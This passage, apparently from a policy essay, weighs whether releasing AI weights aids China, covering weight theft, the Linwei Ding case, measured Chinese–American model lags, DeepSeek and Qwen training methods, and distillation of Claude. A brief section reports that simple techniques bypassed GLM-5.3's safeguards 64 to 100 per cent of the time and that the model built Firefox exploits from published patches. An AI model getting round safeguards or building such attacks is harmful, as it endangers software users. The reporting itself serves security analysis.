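How much the lack of reports proves therefore depends on how often thefts become public. Someone might put the chance that China has stolen a particular model at 50 per cent. If one theft in ten becomes public, the lack of a report should lower that estimate only to about 47 per cent. If nine in ten become public, it should fall to about 9 per cent. For theft by a state, one in ten looks closer to the truth. The lack of reports is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would want to sell or publish what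 they took.

Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. A company that held the weights could generate those answers on its own machines, without paying Anthropic, getting banned or leaving evidence. If Anthropic is right about who was behind the accounts, these companies probably did not have copies of the models they were querying. This counts against the claim that stolen weights flow freely to Chinese industry. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence agencies, which could hold copies without telling any company.

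The lack of evidence of theft is just as much a problem for people who assert that China has already stolen everything. They can't infer successful theft from it, because secrecy would explain it equally well whether or not the thefts happened.

### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. The Wire China reports that he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those to his personal account. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

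Ding began uploading files in May 2022, but Google's security staff did not notice until December 2023, when they saw that he had moved 66 files to his own account. An investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding denied that he had another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Google did not review his activity and find the rest of the files until three weeks later, when someone told the company that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing.

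Ding, a mid-level employee with no special equipment, took a great deal of valuable material from one of the world's most experienced technology companies, and nobody stopped him for over a year. His case makes Andreessen's remarks about research and code more plausible. But Ding's method would not have worked for stealing weights, because nobody can copy 405 billion numbers by screenshot. His job also gave him access to the internal pages he copied, whereas some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to weights to the low tens.

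The chairman of a Chinese start-up asked Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. This was his opinion, not a reliable statement of trade-secret law. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate the ways of stealing know-how, the experts considered human weaknesses, such as careless or disloyal staff, easy for even the least capable attackers to exploit.

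The know-how also seems to have been hard to use. One Chinese company had turned Ding down because Google's systems were so self-contained that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. An investor declined to fund his project because it had too little technical detail to judge. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice then announced that he had intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for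 stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

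The case therefore proves that an insider stole know-how for a private venture, but not that the Chinese state ordered the theft or received anything from it. It also has little bearing on whether to publish weights. If Google had published the weights of all its models, its chip designs and cluster software would have been just as secret and just as exposed to Ding.

### When a stolen copy arrives and what it is worth

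There is hardly any public evidence about how soon China could steal a new model's weights. An intelligence service that already has hidden access to a developer's servers could copy a model on the day training ends, before the developer releases it. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so the service might steal several models in a row through the same access. A service without access might need a year to get it, or might never get it. The claim that China would soon steal the weights anyway is therefore right for a lab it has already penetrated, but may be badly wrong for other labs.

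Once China has the weights, the model works as well for China as it does for its owner. Theft may even give China more than any open release would, because a thief can take a model that the developer never meant to publish or an early version without safeguards.

In other respects a published model is more useful than a stolen one. Volunteers and companies write software for it, adapt it to different chips and share improved versions, and every firm and university in China can use it openly. A spy agency has to limit how many people know about a stolen model. If the agency gave the weights to Alibaba to sell as a service, the original developer could compare the two models' answers and might recognise its own work. The US government could then impose sanctions, as it did in the Ding case.

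These restrictions matter little to an agency that wants the model for its own hacking or intelligence analysis, but they matter a lot to companies, which need customers. The claim that a stolen copy is as good as a published one is therefore roughly true for the Chinese security services and mostly false for Chinese industry.

### Objections to publishing because of theft

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, gave Time the best-known answer to Zuckerberg. He said Zuckerberg admits that hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, but "his solution is to just give it to them for free." This does not refute the argument by itself. If China were certain to have the weights next week, publishing them today would give China almost no extra advantage, and other people would benefit. Miotti's objection requires a reason to think that theft and publication have different results.

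One reason is that theft can fail. If an attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, keeping the weights closed still keeps them from China 40 per cent of the time, whereas publishing them always gives China access. Theft may also take time, and the delay is useful while the model is still ahead of what China has. The developer may also detect the theft partway through a week-long transfer and cut the connection. If it finds out afterwards, it can still fix the security flaw before the next model is ready and warn the people the stolen model might be used against.

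China also has to choose its targets, because its most capable operations are scarce. An agency would presumably use them on the best models available. Spies may not bother with a good but second-rank model, so publishing its weights could give China something it would not have stolen. The benefit to China would usually be small, because it is more likely to have a substitute for a second-rank model already.

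Theft and publication also differ in who gets the model. A theft by Chinese intelligence serves one state, at least at first. Publication also serves other hostile governments, criminals and anyone else with enough hardware. Zuckerberg argued that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check, as long as everyone had similar models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, objected in Time that large actors are not all benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to entrench their power. Zuckerberg's argument does not help against China, because China is itself one of the largest actors.

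Zuckerberg has since accepted that some models may need to stay closed. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. This is consistent with what he said about Chinese spies, because a company may believe that China will get a model whatever happens and still want to keep it from everyone else. The theft argument, even when sound, is therefore not enough on its own to settle whether to publish a model.

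The most practical objection is that poor security is a reason to improve security. Khosla made this point to Andreessen in 2024, when he agreed that the government should provide protection for the most advanced AI and also require it. RAND's security levels show what this would involve. The lower levels are mostly good practice that companies can adopt now. The upper ones are expensive, restrict who may work with the weights, change how companies build data centres, and may take years to put in place. Khosla presumably spoke of a requirement because a developer in a close race may not want to slow down its own researchers.

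Improving security also takes time. If a company completes a very capable model while its defences are at SL2, a plan to reach SL4 in three years will not protect the model in the meantime. The company can still limit access, reduce the number of copies and slow outgoing traffic fairly quickly, but these steps would not help once the weights are published.

### Whom secrecy keeps out

Defenders of openness can accept most of this and still argue that secrecy keeps out the wrong people, those who obey the rules. Developers of closed models deny their weights to universities that want to study them, small companies that want to modify them and allied governments that want to run them on their own computers. A spy who steals the weights gets them without conditions, and the Chinese security services may then be able to do things with an American model that a laboratory in Poland or South Korea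 cannot.

If China steals closed weights without being detected, American officials may plan as though it lacked a capability that it has had for months. An open release lets defenders prepare for attacks that use the model, because everyone knows that China has it.

The reply is persuasive once China has stolen the weights, but before then it ignores the possibility that the theft will fail. It also overstates what allies and small firms lose when weights are closed, since most of them can still buy access to the model through an API. However, they cannot inspect the model, change it freely, or keep using it if the developer or the American government cuts them off. That is a small loss for a business that only wants a chatbot, but a much larger one for a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company or a defence ministry that wants to run a model on an isolated network.

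Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that people shut out of the leading American models would miss out on opportunities is weaker in 2026, because many of those people now download a Chinese model instead.

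## The reply that China would soon build equivalent models anyway

Chinese developers may catch up with an American model without stealing anything. If they do, keeping its weights closed only delays them, by at most the time they need to reach the same level. People who make this reply say that this lag is now a few months, too short to matter.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has made one of the boldest claims about how far China lags. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, he wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers and AI leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Estimates differ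 this much because they depend on which models are compared, what the tests cover and which dates are used.

### Open models and Chinese models

How far Chinese models trail American ones indicates how soon China could build a substitute for a withheld American model. People often confuse this lag with how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which does not indicate when China could build a substitute.

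The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Meta's Llama 3.1 was just 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2024. But Llama is American, so that gap doesn't show how quickly a Chinese company could have built an equivalent model. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese models were always at least four months behind American ones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

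By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and the Chinese and open-weight lags had become similar, though they still differ. Alibaba sells access to some models without publishing their weights, and those count only towards the Chinese lag. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, so K3's lag is up to 11 days shorter if it is counted as a Chinese model rather than an open one.

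American open-weight models have now fallen behind Chinese ones. On December 3, 2026, the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, which was two days old. Raschka found that a closed model had reached Ergo's score 177 days earlier, and that one had reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days earlier. A Chinese developer that downloaded Ergo would therefore get a model about three months behind one it already had, at least by overall score.

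### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Alexander Barry, uses a version limited to hacking and related skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own estimate for those skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates individual Chinese models. Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

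| Measured by | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese behind American | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open behind closed | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 behind American models | General and cyber | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
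| AISI, July 2026 | Open behind closed | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models | General | 93 days |

(CAISI did not state a lag for GLM-5.2. It named the American models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the months follow from their release dates.)

The basic way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind leading models is to score a new open-weight model, find the first day on which a leading model scored at least as high, and count the days in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The lag grows by a day every day until the next such release, so release-day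 figures alone make it look shorter than it usually is.

Raschka counts only models that the public could use. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months, so comparing release dates makes the Chinese companies look more competitive than they are. This matters a great deal when comparing what the two countries' laboratories can do, but less when deciding whether to publish weights, because a developer would rarely publish them long before it was ready to release the model in any form.

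A more awkward problem is that matched dates describe the past, while the reply is about how soon China will match today's best model. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at four months, or 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The two figures would agree if the best score rose steadily, but it jumps whenever a developer releases a better model. Just after a jump, the gap in points is larger although the matched date has not changed. So Raschka's 93 days do not mean that a Chinese model will catch up with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337, within the next 93 days.

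### Why the tests disagree

CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. A model's odds of solving a task depend only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, and every extra 400 points of ability multiply the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

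CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The tests in DeepSeek's own technical report suggest a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to report. Two of CAISI's nine tests also used unpublished tasks, which developers could not easily have trained on. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics contest, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5, but 44 compared with 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. Unpublished tests are probably the better guide to how useful a model will be on new problems.

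CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead, so its results are worth checking against other sources. Tests by Britain's AISI support its finding on cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had matched it to. Opus 4.6 was released four months before GLM-5.2. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

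A model can lag much further behind on one skill than on another. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 security flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on about 20 of the flaws.

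"A matter of weeks" is therefore a fair description of K3's lag in building websites, but not in attacking computers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind overall and guessed six. Open models lag by similar amounts on other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of understanding furniture assembly on which they trailed by about seven months. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which promotes open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete.

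It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range for cyber skills was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it had narrowed by July 2026. But on the general index, Epoch AI's figure for open models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

AISI also warned that its estimate might not hold for the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but it held fairly well. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos Preview at building exploits within about five months, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months is not much longer. This is good evidence for the reply's claim about speed, because one would expect Chinese developers to need the most time to match an exceptional advance.

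### The American help behind the measured lag

All these figures describe how fast Chinese developers have progressed with American help. They have studied Llama's design, trained models on the outputs of American models, and rented American chips in other countries. They would probably take longer if the United States cut off all of this help, so China being six months behind today does not mean that denial would gain only six months.

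If a Chinese company matches an American model after six months, and distillation saved it three months, it would have needed nine without distillation. Nobody knows the real numbers, because no comparable Chinese company has had to work without foreign help. The blogger thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", while Interconnects doubts that distillation explains how Chinese companies keep up.

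Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese companies have stayed roughly half a year behind American ones with about a seventh as much computing power at home. They may be very efficient, but using chips in other countries and training on answers from American models probably also helped.

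How much this weakens the reply depends on what the United States withholds. A developer that keeps its weights closed but sells access to the model does not reduce China's supply of chips, and Chinese firms can still try to distil the model. The measured lag is therefore roughly the right figure for a decision about one ordinary American release. It probably understates the lag under a policy that also restricts chips and distillation, and it may understate the lag for a model that the developer neither publishes nor sells, since no rival can train on its answers.

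### The delays of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule took effect that imposes licensing requirements meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of rented computing power. These companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The *New York Times* had reported, for example, that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

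A week later, a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), described how American measures were affecting two Chinese developers. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month. A person familiar with the matter said the model, which has about 3 trillion weights, was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Zhipu had still hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the person said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

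Moonshot expected an even larger effect. Its major releases usually come about six months apart, but people familiar with its plans said the gap could grow to 12 months or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

These 12 months are the time between Moonshot's releases, not its lag behind American models, which would also grow. If each new Moonshot model starts three months behind the frontier and the company releases one every six months, the lag grows to nine months before the next model arrives and averages six. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. A company short of chips might also start further behind each time. Other Chinese companies could partly fill the gap between Moonshot's releases, as they have before. Between November 2025 and June 2026, CAISI judged models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu in turn to be the most capable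 Chinese or open-weight model.

Reuters' evidence is recent and comes from unnamed people. The rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared, so its effects could only be forecast. Moonshot's forecast also depends on a complete loss of access, which may not happen. The evidence about distillation is stronger, because GLM-5.5 had already missed its planned date. But Zhipu was also finding ways to adapt. That week it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times larger.

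If the account is right, the United States can lengthen the lag. But the delays come from limits on chips and distillation, not from withheld weights. Amazon published Ergo's weights only five days after the article. A lack of chips makes it harder for a company to train any model, while a company that cannot download one American model can still train its own.

Chip limits could still make it more important to withhold weights. If the limits slow Zhipu and Moonshot for a year, American open-weight models may overtake Chinese ones. A Chinese company could then download a model it lacked the chips to train, as NTIA feared in 2024. The reply that China will soon have an equivalent model is therefore strongest when chip controls are failing.

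### When a few months matter

Even a short delay can be valuable if somebody uses it to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any comparable open-weight model existed, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Its authors work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Still, if Anthropic had published the weights in April, Chinese hackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the defenders.

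GLM-5.3 was released with weak safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 per cent of the time. A Chinese intelligence agency would hardly need such techniques, since it could remove the safeguards from its own copy.

Some security problems need a lasting change as well as a head start. The developers of Firefox, a web browser with more than 200 million users, publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people still running the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A five-month delay would help if Firefox's developers used it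 to deliver updates faster, but if they changed nothing, the next fix would expose users in the same way.

A few months matter less to a military project that takes years. Suppose the PLA needs three years to build a command system around a language model, test it and train officers to use it. If the best model arrives five months late, engineers can begin with a weaker one and replace it later. The PLA has asked for systems that can run several models, which makes replacement easier. Withholding one model would then delay the finished system by much less than five months, or not at all.

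The United States could instead try to stay several months ahead permanently by withholding each new model. That would give it a military advantage only if its own forces adopted new models quickly enough to use the lead. The same number of months can also mean a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag on Epoch AI's index equals 7 points, but at twice that pace it equals 14. Thezvi made a similar point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, though "the months are denser now". In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, above the earlier trend.

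If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing. A published model would then be most valuable to a Chinese laboratory for doing that research, provided the laboratory had enough chips to run the model and test the ideas it produced.

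## What DeepSeek and Qwen show about whether China needs theft

In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Many people hold nearly the opposite view and take DeepSeek and Qwen as proof that China can build strong models without theft.

Both sides have evidence because a model has several ingredients, and a company may get each in a different way. The company needs researchers, chips, training data, published methods and usually some methods of its own. It may also use the outputs of other companies' models. DeepSeek has described its V3 and R1 models in enough detail for readers to examine these ingredients separately.

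### How DeepSeek built V3

V3 came out in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every weight takes part in processing every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many small networks, called experts, side by side. When a token reaches such a layer, the model does three things:

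1. It computes a score for each expert, which measures how well that expert suits the token.
2. It sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores.
3. It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and includes the output of any shared experts that process every token.

V3 therefore uses about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. It doesn't save memory, because all 671 billion weights have to be loaded in case a token needs them.

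Training can go wrong if a layer keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy was to penalise uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on an adjustable number added to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers this number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. It affects which experts the layer chooses, but not how much weight their outputs get.

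DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 needs for long texts. To predict the next token, a language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it normally stores keys, which help determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry the information to take from it, so memory use grows with the length of the text. V3 instead uses a learned matrix to compress each token's internal representation into a much shorter list of numbers. It stores only that list and a small key recording the token's position, and other learned matrices recover the full keys and values from the list. DeepSeek reports that the model performs about as well as it would with ordinary attention.

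DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers after the American export rules of 2022, and its connections between chips are slower than those of the H100, which Nvidia sold elsewhere. Slow connections are a serious problem for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, which constantly sends tokens between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that does most of this sending while the chips are calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual sixteen-bit ones but faster to process.

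### What the $5.6 million covers

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million. About 96 per cent of that was for pre-training, the first stage, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek states that the figure excludes its earlier research and its trial experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it is only chip-hours multiplied by a price. A company that had to buy 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would need about $61 million before it could start. The final stage of training accounts for only 5,000 chip-hours, but it used answers from an early R1-type model, which DeepSeek must have trained separately.

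Within those limits, the figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported slightly more, so its account doesn't depend on a secret shortcut.

V3's cost is also less surprising than a direct comparison with GPT-4 suggests. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, about 14 times as much, but it came out 21 months earlier. Until 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If that had continued, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $13 million by December 2024. The two models' cost figures may not count the same things, but this rough comparison suggests that V3 cost about half what the trend predicted.

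### How R1 learned to reason

R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without any worked examples. Its training repeated these steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. A program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on test cases. It also gives a reward for using the required format.
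3. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In the last step, the software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

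DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization. It simplifies an older OpenAI method that also trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Leaving out the second model saves a lot of memory and computing power.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers had it answer each problem repeatedly and used its most common answer.

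R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand conversational examples, more reinforcement learning, and about 800,000 further examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems that an earlier version of the model had answered correctly.

The method works best when a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. R1 was also not much better than V3 at software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long for large-scale training.

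### Qwen and the models that followed

Alibaba's Qwen team used many of the same ideas. The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token, following DeepSeek's approach of using many small experts. In Alibaba's own tests of the two models after pre-training alone, it beat DeepSeek's V3 on 14 of 15 measures.

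The Qwen team trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, more than twice as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. Earlier Qwen models produced trillions of those tokens. One extracted text from PDF files, another cleaned up that text, and others generated textbooks, questions and answers, and code.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, so the largest Qwen3 model needed about 45 per cent more arithmetic than V3. If Alibaba used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did and paid the same price, a rough estimate of the pre-training cost is nearly $8 million. This estimate leaves out the same things as DeepSeek's figure, as well as the other seven models in the family. One of those, a dense model with 32 billion weights, is about a seventh the size of the largest model but needed about 45 per cent more arithmetic to train, because it uses all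 its weights for every token.

Many other Chinese developers have since released strong models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen such organisations. In a public ranking based on users' votes, 22 models from five Chinese companies placed above the best American open-weight model in December 2025. They included Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a model from Meituan, which is best known for food delivery. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 models followed in 2026. A single theft or one exceptional team is unlikely to explain so many strong models from different companies.

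### Researchers and methods

DeepSeek has capable researchers. Guo and colleagues name 18 core contributors to R1 and describe what many of them did. Junxiao Song, for example, proposed the group comparison method and wrote its first version. The author list shows that DeepSeek had people who could invent methods as well as copy them, though it doesn't show where they trained.

DeepSeek and Qwen also relied heavily on published work, much of it American. DeepSeek's V3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and its mixture of experts builds on other Google papers. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens at once, an idea from Meta's published research. Meta has used Chinese research too. Its Llama models, like V3 and Qwen3, encode word order with a technique from Zhuiyi, a Chinese company. Reading published papers isn't theft, but a company that relies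 on them would progress more slowly if others stopped publishing.

DeepSeek's most original work on V3 made models cheaper to train and run. R1-Zero was a more important advance, because it showed publicly that a model could learn to reason from checkable answers alone. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, but it kept its method secret and hid most of o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself. Still, DeepSeek already knew the goal was achievable, which made it easier to decide how to use scarce computing power. R1 is good evidence that DeepSeek can do research, but weaker evidence that it would have built a reasoning model first.

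### Chips

The claim of independence is weakest on chips. DeepSeek needed Nvidia's chips for V3, and Nvidia also made the connections between them. DeepSeek could have acquired the chips, which were H800s, without any wrongdoing, because Nvidia could legally sell that model to China until October 2023.

Moonshot faces a more serious accusation. In July 2026 a White House official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. If the official was right, Moonshot benefited from a breach of export controls, which would not be theft of an American model.

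DeepSeek's methods get more out of each chip but don't remove the need for chips. Its models can run on Huawei's chips, but training a frontier model is much more demanding than running one. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot in November 2026 also suggest that Chinese developers still depend on American hardware.

### Training data and the outputs of American models

DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model (the model after pre-training) on ordinary web pages and e-books, without any synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's answers in the last part of pre-training. Other companies that have collected web pages since ChatGPT appeared, including American ones, probably have the same problem.

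This denial covers only pre-training, though Guo and colleagues trace most of the data used in R1's later training to DeepSeek's own models. OpenAI still accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, according to TechInformed.

Distillation has since become an industry in China. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The review found that some companies now sell or develop software that automates distillation, and that specialist workers prepare the results for training. The House committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of the outside help may be voluntary.

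Anthropic published the most detailed numbers, one set in February 2026 and another in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An exchange is one request to Anthropic's Claude models and the answer.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
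| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Alibaba's total number of exchanges is nearly 190 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in the main round of fine-tuning for R1. But exchanges don't correspond one-to-one with finished training examples, because one programming task may take many exchanges and a company will throw away answers it doesn't like. Alibaba also used Claude for research and engineering, such as building its training systems.

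Some details suggest that these companies valued Claude's answers highly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the replies for training. Passing off another model's replies can make a company's hosted service look better than its own model is, but it can't mislead anyone who downloads the weights and tests them.

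All of these attributions come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and supports export controls. American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese firms on September 8, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither set of disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but the best test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without Claude's answers.

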